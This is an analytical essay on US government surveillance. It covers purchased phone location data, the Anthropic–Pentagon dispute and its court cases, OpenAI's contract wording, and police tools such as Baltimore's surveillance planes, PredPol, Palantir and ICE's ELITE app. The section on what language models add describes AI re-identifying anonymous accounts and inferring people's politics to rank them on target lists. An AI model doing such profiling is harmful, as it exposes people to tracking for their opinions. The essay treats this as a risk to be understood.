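Agencies can also buy phone location records from data brokers. Weather apps, games and coupon apps ask for a phone's location, and some contain code that sends it to brokers. Resch explains in *Surveillance for Sale* that brokers also collect locations from the automated auctions that sell advertising space, in which the app may broadcast the phone's position and advertising number to many bidders. The records usually include that number rather than a name, but a phone that spends most nights at one address is not hard to connect with a person.

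The Department of Defense admits buying commercial data but has not revealed how much. Just Security lists what lawmakers and the press have uncovered. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and the Defense Intelligence Agency received phone location data that included devices in the United States. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day. Security Magazine reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's director, James Adams, has since told a Senate hearing that the agency buys commercial data.

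Agencies argue that *Carpenter* covers only data that the government compels a company to produce. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, quotes the official position that buying commercial data for intelligence purposes requires no warrant. The argument has some basis, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not a broker's private collection of data, and officers can ordinarily buy what any customer can buy. A foreign spy service could also buy many of the same records, so a warrant rule would bind only the American government.

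*Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) questions the assumption that the Amendment can never apply to a purchase, and *Chatrie* has strengthened its case. The Court held that people do not surrender their privacy by using ordinary phone services, which generate most brokers' data. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Resch, compares the purchases to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key. The comparison assumes that brokers, like the landlord, have no right to sell access, but brokers say that phone users agreed to the sale when they accepted an app's terms. If courts find that consent meaningless, as the reasoning in *Chatrie* suggests they might, the case for warrantless purchases becomes very weak. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

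### The framework, the memorandum and the bills

In 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a common policy framework for commercially available information. It calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data, meaning data that contains a substantial volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal amount of information about activities that establish someone's pattern of life over an extended period. Possible protections include limits on access, written justification, and deletion of Americans' details. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset is sensitive and which protections it needs. According to Just Security, the framework does not name location tracking data as sensitive.

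An agency that bought the locations of every phone at the protest for one afternoon could argue that a few hours do not reveal anyone's pattern of life. It would have a harder time denying that data on 50,000 people is a substantial volume, but the agency itself would decide. The framework also applies only to the intelligence agencies, and Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app data, is not one.

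In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded both. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced them with a general statement that national security agencies shall not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The statement adds little, since the law already forbids unlawful surveillance, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

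The memorandum ordered officials to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex, within 90 days, or by early September. No such policy appears to have become public by early December, so nobody outside the government can say whether a detailed equivalent of the rescinded ban exists.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

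Reformers had hoped to attach a ban to the renewal of Section 702, the law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Congress could not agree on a renewal, and the law lapsed on 12 June 2026. According to Resch, the surveillance can continue until about March 2027 under existing court approvals. The agencies have therefore lost little so far, but reformers no longer have the deadline that gave them bargaining power.

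### What language models add

Older data fusion software needs a shared identifier, such as a phone number, to link two records, while language models can link them using what somebody wrote and how they wrote it. Just Security cites studies in which AI agents matched anonymous online accounts to their owners' LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some of the people in a set of anonymized interviews.

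The models also process reports, transcripts and posts without analysts having to sort them into categories first, which removes much of the labour that the Army's programme of the 1960s required.

An analyst can also start from an opinion and ask who holds it. Studies have found that language models can infer people's politics from text that does not state them. Just Security notes that an analyst could ask such a system who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest against immigration raids, or to organise a rally against abortion. The answer would be a target list that ranks people by their views. If the data was on public sale, the warrant rule, as agencies read it, would not prevent the search. Directive 5200.27 and the Privacy Act should prevent it, but both contain exceptions, and anyone on the list would have to learn of it before challenging it.

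Such a list would contain mistakes. One study found that five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. Models have improved since, but a more persuasive system can make it harder for an analyst to disagree. Analysts may also lose their careers if they ignore a warning that proves correct, but will probably face no consequences for acting on a false one.

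Defenders of the technology can argue that analysts have always drawn conclusions from people's writing, and that a model that finds a bomber's anonymous account is useful. This argument holds when investigators start with a crime, but it is much less persuasive when they start with an opinion and look for everyone who shares it.

### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for them to allow analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the department "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

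The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons from emails between its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The first reason applies fairly well to the market in purchased data. Amodei has publicly pointed out that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

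On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but told it to accept all lawful uses by 27 February. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

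The formal designation, dated 3 March, followed under two laws meant to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. It challenged the government's use of section 3252 of Title 10 in a federal trial court in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and violated section 3252. That section defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. The department had warned in its memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.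 Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down the model once the department had installed it.

Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor, and she did not hold that a supplier may dictate how the military uses its product. She objected that the department had gone on to punish Anthropic and had tried to cut the company off from customers that had nothing to do with the military.

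The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation during the case because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the department. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

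On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed to the Ninth Circuit against Lin's March order.

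Until a court rules otherwise, Anthropic has won under one law and remains excluded under the other. Neither case is about whether the military may use AI to watch Americans. Another supplier that insists on a contract term forbidding that use could lose its defence business for months or years while judges consider whether the punishment was legal.

### OpenAI's clause, word by word

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes what the company calls the relevant language, but not the whole contract. That language first allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had rejected, and then adds limits.

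The first limit on surveillance applies only to "intelligence activities". It requires any handling of "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, Executive Order 12333 and other named laws, all of which the department already had to obey. It does not cover a unit outside intelligence, such as one that helps the police with a protest. Officials can also argue that it does not protect records on public sale, because those are not private.

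The next sentence bans "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Almost any internal rule constrains monitoring in some way, so the word "unconstrained" excludes much monitoring from the ban. The closing phrase makes the ban depend on laws that the agencies interpret as allowing the purchases.

The last limit bars using the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Act is a prohibition that leaves room for exceptions, and the clause brings all of them into the contract. If the president invoked the Insurrection Act, soldiers could use OpenAI's system to help make arrests. Guard members under a governor could use it for police work if they had access, because the Posse Comitatus Act does not cover them. If the Office of Legal Counsel is right that watching automated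 alerts is not direct participation, soldiers could use the system for that too.

The clause is still useful because the Act is so hard to enforce. By repeating the legal ban, it makes a violation of the Act a breach of contract as well, which gives one private company a reason to object.

After criticism of the agreement, OpenAI announced additional wording on 2 March. It is considerably stronger, but several of its terms matter:

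| Added words | What they do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with applicable laws" | Tie the new ban to the Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes | Whether the ban goes further than those laws or stops where they stop |
| "shall not be intentionally used" | Forbid planned surveillance | Data on Americans that a search for foreigners sweeps up |
| "domestic surveillance" | Name the activity without the word "mass", so watching one person could count | What surveillance means, since the contract language does not define it |
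| "U.S. persons and nationals" | Protect citizens and permanent residents | Tourists, foreign students and others in the same crowd |
| "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" | Cover more than one form of watching | Analysis after the event, if officials do not regard it as monitoring |
| "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" | Cover purchased records | Whether a phone's advertising number is "identifiable" |

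The reference to purchased records is the most valuable part of OpenAI's agreement, because it forbids something that the agencies believe the law allows. The department could still argue that the words "consistent with applicable laws" exempt purchases because they are lawful. But that reading would make the reference to commercial data pointless, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a contract with no effect. The department's own narrow definitions are a greater danger. The Office of Legal Counsel has already read "surveillance" in another military rule to mean little more than tracking specific individuals.

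The March addition may also conflict with the earlier sentence on law enforcement. If the police ask soldiers to follow a listed American through the square, the Posse Comitatus Act might allow it as support, but the March wording forbids deliberate tracking. Lawyers usually give priority to the more specific term, which here is probably the ban on tracking. A government lawyer could reply that the March wording concerns intelligence work and that a separate sentence covers the police. The published extracts don't show which reading is correct.

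OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", so that a later change in the law would not loosen the terms. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons but cites Executive Order 12333 and the Posse Comitatus Act without saying which version applies. The department also told OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That promise may protect Americans more than any of the contract's definitions, since those agencies hold much of the data.

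### Who should set the limits

The department argues that an elected government should decide what the military may do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The department's chief technology officer has said that no extra restriction is needed because the law and department policies already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans.

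This argument has considerable merit. If each supplier wrote its own rules, soldiers would work under different company policies that no voter had approved and that could change with a new chief executive. A company might also restrict uses that most citizens support. In his public refusal, Amodei conceded the main principle, that the department and not private companies makes military decisions.

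But the argument depends on elected representatives having set the limits, and they have not done so for purchased data. The House voted to restrict the purchases, the Senate never voted, and agencies kept buying under their own reading of *Carpenter*. The executive branch wrote the manual, the directive and the opinions on what counts as police work, and it can revise them without a vote in Congress. The department's request for "all lawful uses" covers whatever its own lawyers consider lawful, including buying location data on a whole city.

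The weakness of Anthropic's position is that a ban adopted by one company can end with that company's contract. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight other firms, including OpenAI, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". A limit that relies on suppliers fails as soon as one agrees to work without it, and only Congress can impose a limit that survives a change of supplier.

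### Whether the companies could enforce their terms

The district court called Anthropic's terms a "purely contractual limit". The company could not see what the department typed into Claude. The version for national security users recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. It would have learned of a breach only if a customer, a contractor or a journalist told it. The department complained in a memorandum that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. It based this on one executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had already confirmed that the company did not object.

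Anthropic had no technical means of stopping an operation and could not check whether anyone followed the restrictions. This weakens both the department's argument that they threatened operations and Anthropic's argument that they safeguarded Americans. In practice, the restrictions would have worked through the department's lawyers, who would have had to tell a commander that the contract forbade a particular use. That would help in an organisation that generally follows written rules, but much less if its leaders wanted the surveillance.

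OpenAI claims to have solved this problem with technology. Its models run only on cloud servers, where it controls the safety software, including classifiers that check how people are using the model. OpenAI employees with security clearances also assist the department. The company says this arrangement lets it verify independently that the department respects its limits. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press, though he wrote it on the day OpenAI won the business his company had lost.

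OpenAI can observe more than Anthropic could. But a classifier screening a request to find everyone in a dataset who attended a certain event may not be able to detect whether the people are Americans, where the records came from or who will receive the answer. An employee with a security clearance who notices a problem can tell OpenAI's management but generally cannot tell the public about classified work. If OpenAI concludes that the department has broken the agreement, it says its remedy would be to terminate the contract. Standard federal contracts often require a supplier to continue work during a dispute, although agreements for new technology do not always use the standard terms.

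The presidential memorandum of June 2026 may remove part of this protection. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their staff depend on, or disable or degrade it. A classifier that blocks a request prevents a use. The same sentence mentions changes made "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", and if that condition also applies to blocking, OpenAI can reply that the department approved its classifiers when it signed. If the condition doesn't apply to blocking, the memorandum requires the department to remove the one feature that makes OpenAI's terms easier to enforce than Anthropic's. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

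At the protest, a supplier's terms would cover only its own part of the operation. OpenAI's model might write summaries for the police commander or link purchased phone records to names, while another company's software matched faces. The March wording should stop OpenAI's model from linking the records, at least for Americans, but the department could have another supplier link them. The wording would not restrict the face matching either. A protester who found out could not normally sue to enforce OpenAI's contract with the government. OpenAI could withdraw, but it would first have to discover what its model was doing, and it would then risk the same treatment Anthropic received for refusing.

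## When the technology itself moves to the police: documented cases

Neither OpenAI's contract with the Department of Defense nor the Posse Comitatus Act limits what other companies sell to a city police force. The Act restricts the use of military personnel for policing, so it does not stop a detective from using a camera that an Air Force team designed. Under *Red Feather*, soldiers may even deliver the camera and train the detective to use it.

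### Surplus equipment and software from the market

Section 2576a of Title 10 lets the Department of Defense give police forces equipment it no longer needs. Officials call this the 1033 programme, after the section of a 1996 act that created it in its present form. The police pay only for delivery and upkeep. Since the 1990s the department has handed over goods that originally cost more than $7 billion, from office chairs to rifles and mine-resistant trucks.

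In 2014 police in Ferguson, Missouri, confronted protesters with armoured vehicles and military-style rifles, and President Obama then restricted what the programme could supply. President Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2017, President Biden imposed new ones in 2022, and in 2025 Trump cancelled those too and told officials to send more. Congress has written a shorter list into the statute, which bars bayonets, most grenades, and armed drones and tracked vehicles, but not unarmed surveillance drones. It also requires police forces to certify every year, with their local government's approval, that they have public rules on using sensitive items. Checks have sometimes been poor. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a police agency and obtained more than 100 sensitive items for it, including night-vision goggles.

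Software seldom reaches the police this way, because the military usually licenses programs rather than owning them, and companies can sell the same programs to the police directly.

| | Surplus equipment (1033 programme) | Software bought on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Department of Defense keeps title to weapons, armoured vehicles and other sensitive items | The supplier, which licenses it |
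| Cost to the police | Delivery and upkeep | A subscription, which a donor sometimes pays |
| Federal conditions | Banned items, annual certification, training | Usually none aimed at the technology |
| Who can withdraw it | The Department of Defense | The supplier, by ending the contract |
| Public record | Published lists of transfers | The contract, if the city releases it |

Some American cities require the elected council to approve any surveillance technology, whatever its origin, before the police acquire it. These rules cover software as well as trucks, but they work only if the council hears about the acquisition. In Baltimore in 2016, the mayor and the council learned of the police surveillance plane from the press.

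### Wide-area filming, from Iraq to Baltimore

In the Iraq war, insurgents killed many American troops with roadside bombs, usually buried when nobody was watching the road. Ross McNutt, an Air Force officer, led a team that built a surveillance system called Angel Fire. A plane circled over a city, photographed the whole area about once a second and stored every image. After an explosion, analysts could go back through the images, find the vehicle that had stopped at that spot and trace it back to the house it had come from. The Marines began using the system in Iraq in 2007.

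McNutt left the Air Force and founded Persistent Surveillance Systems, which put a civilian version of the idea into small Cessnas. The company flew over Ciudad Juárez in Mexico and Compton in California. Dayton, Ohio, considered hiring it in 2013 but dropped the plan after residents objected.

Baltimore's police began a trial of aerial surveillance in January 2016 without telling the public. Two Texas philanthropists, Laura and John Arnold, paid for it through a local charity, so the police never had to ask the city for money. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the flights that August. By its account, the plane was overhead in June when protesters gathered at the courthouse to hear the verdict on an officer charged over the death of Freddie Gray, who was fatally injured in police custody. The city had used a system designed to find bombers during a protest, although its stated purpose in Baltimore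 was to solve shootings and other serious crimes.

The second trial was public. In April 2020 the city's spending board approved it by three votes to two. The Arnolds again paid for it, and the planes flew from May to the end of October, covering about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Each image covered about 32 square miles and showed a person as a blurred dot. When someone reported a murder, a shooting, an armed robbery or a carjacking, the company's analysts followed the dots to and from the scene and looked for places where they passed a street camera or a number-plate reader, which could supply a face or a registration number. The police kept the images for 45 days, or longer if a case needed them.

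RAND, the research institute that evaluated the trial, published interim findings that did not establish whether the planes had helped the police solve more cases. Analysts could help only when a crime took place outdoors, in daylight and at a known time, and such crimes may be easier to solve anyway, so a fair comparison is hard. Baltimore recorded 348 murders in 2019 and 335 in 2020, too small a difference to credit to the planes.

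Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a local campaign group, had sued with two residents before the flights began. A trial judge refused to stop the planes, and a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states, agreed, two to one. The city's spending board, under a new mayor who opposed the programme, ended the contract in February 2021. The police deleted most of the images but kept about a seventh for some 200 cases. The city then argued that the court had nothing left to decide, but the judges disagreed because the police could still use the images they had kept.

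In June 2021 the full Fourth Circuit ruled 8–7 in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* that police conducted a search whenever they consulted the aerial images, and that doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. Chief Judge Roger Gregory relied on *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's ruling on phone location records. The city stressed that its images showed people only as dots. Gregory answered that police could identify someone from a dot that left the same house every morning, and that they had other cameras and records to supply the name. The planes did not fly at night, but he thought people's habits were regular enough for analysts to resume tracking them the next day. He distinguished older cases that allowed police to observe from aircraft without a warrant because those involved brief looks at one place.

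Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote the main dissent. He argued that the images revealed little by themselves and that judges should not take a tool from a city with more than 300 murders a year whose elected leaders had approved it in a public vote. His point about democracy has some force for the second trial but none for the first, which no elected official had approved.

The ruling would only partly help the people in the protest example, since a drone over one square for an afternoon records far less than planes over a whole city for six months. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court has since treated obtaining two hours of phone location data as a search, which makes a short flight harder to defend, although phone data can also track people inside buildings, where aerial cameras can't see them.

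The link between Baltimore and Iraq is well supported, because the same engineer sold the same method. Only the design connects them, since the city hired a private company that used its own system and no soldiers took part. An army that does not know who the enemy is has reason to record everyone and search the recording later, and the court's majority found this feature unconstitutional. The majority did not rely on the system's military past, though, and a company that had developed the same cameras for traffic planning would have lost for the same reasons.

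### Predator drones that belong to the border agency

Predators, which are plainly military aircraft, flew over protests in 2020 and 2025. US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has flown unarmed Predators since 2005. It bought them from the manufacturer, not through the 1033 programme, and its own civilian staff fly them.

On 29 May 2020, four days after George Floyd's murder, one of these drones left its usual work near the northern border and circled over Minneapolis. Hobbyists spotted its track on a flight-tracking website. The agency said other federal officers had asked for live video and then decided they did not need it. The New York Times later reported that Homeland Security's drones, planes and helicopters had filmed protests in 15 cities that summer, for at least 270 hours in total. In June 2025 the agency confirmed that it was flying Predators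 over Los Angeles to help protect officers on immigration operations, and denied watching protest activity. Homeland Security then posted drone footage of the unrest on social media.

The flights and the agency's explanations are on the record, but whether anyone used the footage to identify protesters can only be inferred. The agency said in 2020 that the cameras could not make out faces from that height, and no public document contradicts this.

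The legal outcome depended on who employed the crew. An Air Force crew on the same flight would have come under the Posse Comitatus Act and the defense secretary's rules, but a border agency crew comes under neither. The border agency already lends its drones out, and records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show nearly 700 flights for other agencies between 2010 and 2012. Because of their military origin, these drones can stay in the air for a long time at a height where few people notice them, which police helicopters cannot do.

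### Predictive policing, from insurgents to burglars

In the late 2000s a group around the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), including the mathematician George Mohler and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, used seismologists' equations to model crime. The equations describe how one earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglaries follow a similar pattern because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded. The US Army's research office helped fund the group's work. The group applied the same type of model to burglaries in Los Angeles and to civilian deaths in Iraq, where one attack also tended to follow another.

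Mohler and Brantingham helped to found PredPol, a company that sold the crime version to police from 2012. The program divides a city into boxes of about 150 metres a side and estimates the rate of crime in each:

λ = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual rate, and the sum runs over past crimes in the box, each at a time tᵢ. The average number of further crimes each one sets off is θ, and ω is how fast the effect fades. Suppose a box normally has one burglary every 100 days, so μ is 0.01 a day, and suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A new burglary adds 0.02, which triples the rate to 0.03 a day. About half of the increase is gone after a week. The program lists the boxes with the highest rates, and officers patrol them when they have time.

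Even in the box with the new burglary, the chance that nothing happens that day is about 97%. A program that estimated every rate perfectly would still send officers to places where no crime occurred on most days.

In 2015, PredPol's founders and colleagues reported field trials of the program in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The map boxes it chose contained between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as those chosen by police analysts. In Los Angeles, the researchers also randomly assigned each day to the program or an analyst and gave officers maps that looked the same. Patrols on the program's days were associated with an average 7.4% fall in crime, while patrols on the analysts' days had no significant effect. Random assignment makes this better evidence than there is for most police technology, but several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol.

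In 2023, The Markup, a technology news site, checked the program's record in Plainfield, New Jersey. PredPol had made 23,631 predictions for the town between February and December 2018, about 80 a day. Fewer than 100 of them, or less than half of one percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported.

The two results are compatible. The trial measured how many of the crimes fell inside the chosen boxes, and The Markup measured how many of the boxes had a crime in them. How good the system looks depends on the choice of denominator, as with false alerts in face matching. The Markup's figure alone cannot show whether PredPol did better than chance in Plainfield, but it does show how often the program would have sent an officer there to a box that had a crime. Patrols are unlikely to have lowered the figure by scaring burglars away, because the Plainfield police admitted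 that they had hardly used the program.

Researchers also disagree about whether the program was fair. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published equation on drug arrests in Oakland, California. The equation sent simulated patrols mostly to Black and poor districts, although surveys suggested that drug use was spread across the city. Officers who patrol a district make arrests there, and those arrests raise its score. PredPol replied that it never forecast drug crime and used crimes that victims report, which depend less on where officers go. In 2018 Brantingham and colleagues examined the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the program's days and the analysts' days. That comparison cannot settle whether either was fair, because the analysts may have sent patrols to the same places. In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo studied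 millions of PredPol's predictions for 38 police forces and found that they fell most heavily on Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods.

Police forces and cities abandoned PredPol without a court ordering them to. Kent Police dropped it in 2018. The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the records were too inconsistent to show whether it worked, and the department gave it up in 2020, citing pandemic budget constraints. Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to adopt the program, banned predictive policing that year. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.

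The Army's funding and the study of deaths in Iraq are documented, but the common description of PredPol as battlefield software turned on American cities rests mostly on inference. The group published its burglary and Iraq studies at about the same time, and the mathematics came from earthquake modeling. The problems that ended PredPol were that the crimes it tried to predict were rare and its data reflected past policing, and both would have affected a civilian product just as much.

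### Palantir and city police

Palantir, founded in 2003, received early funding from In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the Central Intelligence Agency. Palantir's first major product, Gotham, let intelligence analysts search many databases at once and link people, places and events. The Army remains a major customer. According to AFSC (2026), a Quaker campaign group, an agreement worth up to $10 billion between 2025 and 2035 combines 75 contracts, including those for Maven.

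The Los Angeles police were among the first American forces to use Gotham. From 2011 they used it in Operation LASER, a programme aimed at people they considered likely to commit violence. According to the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who spent years studying the force, officers gave a person five points each for a violent crime on their record, an arrest with a handgun, gang membership, and being on parole or probation, plus one point for every recorded encounter with the police. Officers then put the highest scorers on a bulletin, with a file on each, and went looking for them.

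The last rule can keep a man on the list even if he has done nothing wrong. An officer stops him because he is on the list, and the stop adds a point that makes him more likely to stay there.

The consultants who designed LASER reported that murders in the first district to use it fell by about 23% a month. In 2019, the force's inspector general could not tell whether the programme had reduced crime. He also found that 44% of the people on the list whose files he reviewed had been arrested for a violent crime at most once. The force had suspended the list in 2018, and it ended the rest of LASER in 2019 after residents campaigned against the programme.

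In New Orleans, Palantir provided its software for free from 2012 as part of a city campaign against murder. Analysts used it to map connections between people and identify those likely to shoot someone or be shot. The Verge reported the arrangement in 2018, and city council members told its reporter they had not known about it. The city let the agreement lapse within weeks. A separate evaluation found that murders had fallen by about 17% during the wider campaign, but the campaign also offered jobs and social services, so how much of the fall came from the software is unknown.

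As in Baltimore's first trial, the product was a gift, so it bypassed the step at which elected officials would normally have asked questions. The gift, rather than Palantir's intelligence background, kept the council uninformed, and a start-up with no military customers could also have given its product away. The scoring in Los Angeles needed little more than a spreadsheet, and Gotham made it faster to gather the records behind each name.

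### ICE and the ELITE tool

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, has used Palantir's Investigative Case Management system since the mid-2010s. The work grew quickly in Trump's second term. 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* reported from procurement records that in April 2025 ICE paid the company tens of millions of dollars to modify the system for "complete target analysis of known populations". In January 2026 ICE awarded Palantir a further $34 million for the next version without inviting other bids, saying only Palantir could build it. *‘Domestic Terrorism’* (2026), an analysis of ICE contracts by the British newspaper Byline Times, reports that the system must combine ICE's case files with the FBI's criminal records, the government's fingerprint and face database, and a network that links police forces across the country.

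A newer tool, ELITE, produces a target list for officers in the field. According to Fortune (2026), it uses data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and other government databases to generate files and leads on people ICE believes it can deport. The tool became widely known when Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media that it marks possible targets on a map and scores how likely each person is to live at the address shown. The report's headline described it as an app for finding neighbourhoods to raid.

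That score estimates where a person lives, not whether ICE may lawfully deport them, so an officer who reads 90% as the chance of a justified arrest has misunderstood it. When officers choose an area because the map shows many targets there, they also encounter everyone else on the street, none of whom the software has assessed. A face match at the protest, by contrast, concerns the person the police then stop. No public figures show how often ELITE's addresses are wrong or how many of the people it lists cannot lawfully be deported.

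The existing limits on ELITE concern its data. Patients gave their addresses to Medicaid to get health care, and several states sued to keep that data from ICE. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the transfers in August 2025, then in late December allowed ICE to receive basic details such as addresses. Federal law also requires agencies to assess the privacy effects of such systems. ICE never published an assessment for ELITE, and it gave new recruits access to the tool before they passed background checks, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026).

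In 2025 a Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was building a master database for the government and called it a "data processor" that supplies tools for customers to use on their own data, according to Documented's *Immigrant Advocates Are Targeting Tech* (2025). Palantir also defended the ICE contract to its own staff on an internal page that 404 Media published. The "data processor" description is accurate in that ICE decides whom to look for and which records to load, but it leaves all responsibility for limits with the customer, even though Palantir is paid to make such searches easier. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, tried to write some limits into their contracts. Outsiders know little about the terms that apply to ICE. Just Futures Law, a group of immigration lawyers, has sued for the contracts, the training material and Palantir's messages with the agency, according to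 404 Media.

### Did Palantir research protest prediction for the Army?

In January 2026, Byline Times reported that Palantir had developed tools for the US Army to track protesters before it built ICE's system. If true, this would be the clearest case of software for monitoring political dissent moving from the armed forces to a civilian agency.

Much of the article is well supported. The Army Research Laboratory, which does the Army's basic science, worked on forecasting protests against Trump during his first term, using social media, location data and maps of who knew whom. One of its scientists listed predicting social unrest from social media among her interests. Palantir began working with the laboratory in 2018 and won a $91 million contract for AI development in 2020. In 2022, Palantir received awards of $99.9 million and up to $229 million to spread its tools across the Department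 of Defense.

The article cites no document that connects these two sets of facts. It infers that Palantir took part in the protest research because the company worked for the same laboratory, and that the results reached ICE because ICE's requirements look "virtually identical". The listed requirements are to pool data from several agencies, reveal connections, rank subjects and send alerts. Almost any modern police database does these things, including some that no army ever used. A laboratory with hundreds of scientists can also buy a company's software for one project while other staff study protests. The inference could still be correct, and a contract or research report naming Palantir would prove it.

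### The files on observers in Maine

Evidence from a lawsuit in Maine shows more directly what ICE has recorded about people who watch its operations. In January 2026, ICE sent 24 teams to the state. Xenia Pantos, a therapist in Portland, stopped for a few minutes on the way to work to watch some agents. Hours later, a man who said he was from Homeland Security called Pantos's spouse, Carly Williams, whose car Pantos had been driving. He warned Williams to tell Pantos to stop because people who did such things were going on a domestic terrorist watchlist. The couple told NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026) that when they drove back from Quebec in their other car in March, an officer at the border asked Williams about the car Pantos had used that morning in January.

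Two other observers, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, had sued in February, and the couple later joined them. Government lawyers told the court that a search of federal records had found nothing on Hilton or Fagan. They acknowledged that agents had suggested otherwise, and argued that the remarks broke department policy. Homeland Security had emailed that policy to its Boston office only hours before giving the email to the court, according to Mother Jones (2026). On 23 March Judge John Woodcock refused an emergency order, with no evidence before him that the department kept a database of protesters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026).

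In April Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, repeated the denial in a letter to members of Congress. He wrote that the department had no "separate, standalone database" of people whom agents had met but not arrested, but that information about them was "treated as an official government record". He said ICE collects this information from people it suspects of crimes or regards as a danger to officers. An ACLU lawyer quoted by NPR pointed out that senior officials have described filming agents as a threat to officers, so the second group could include people who only filmed agents.

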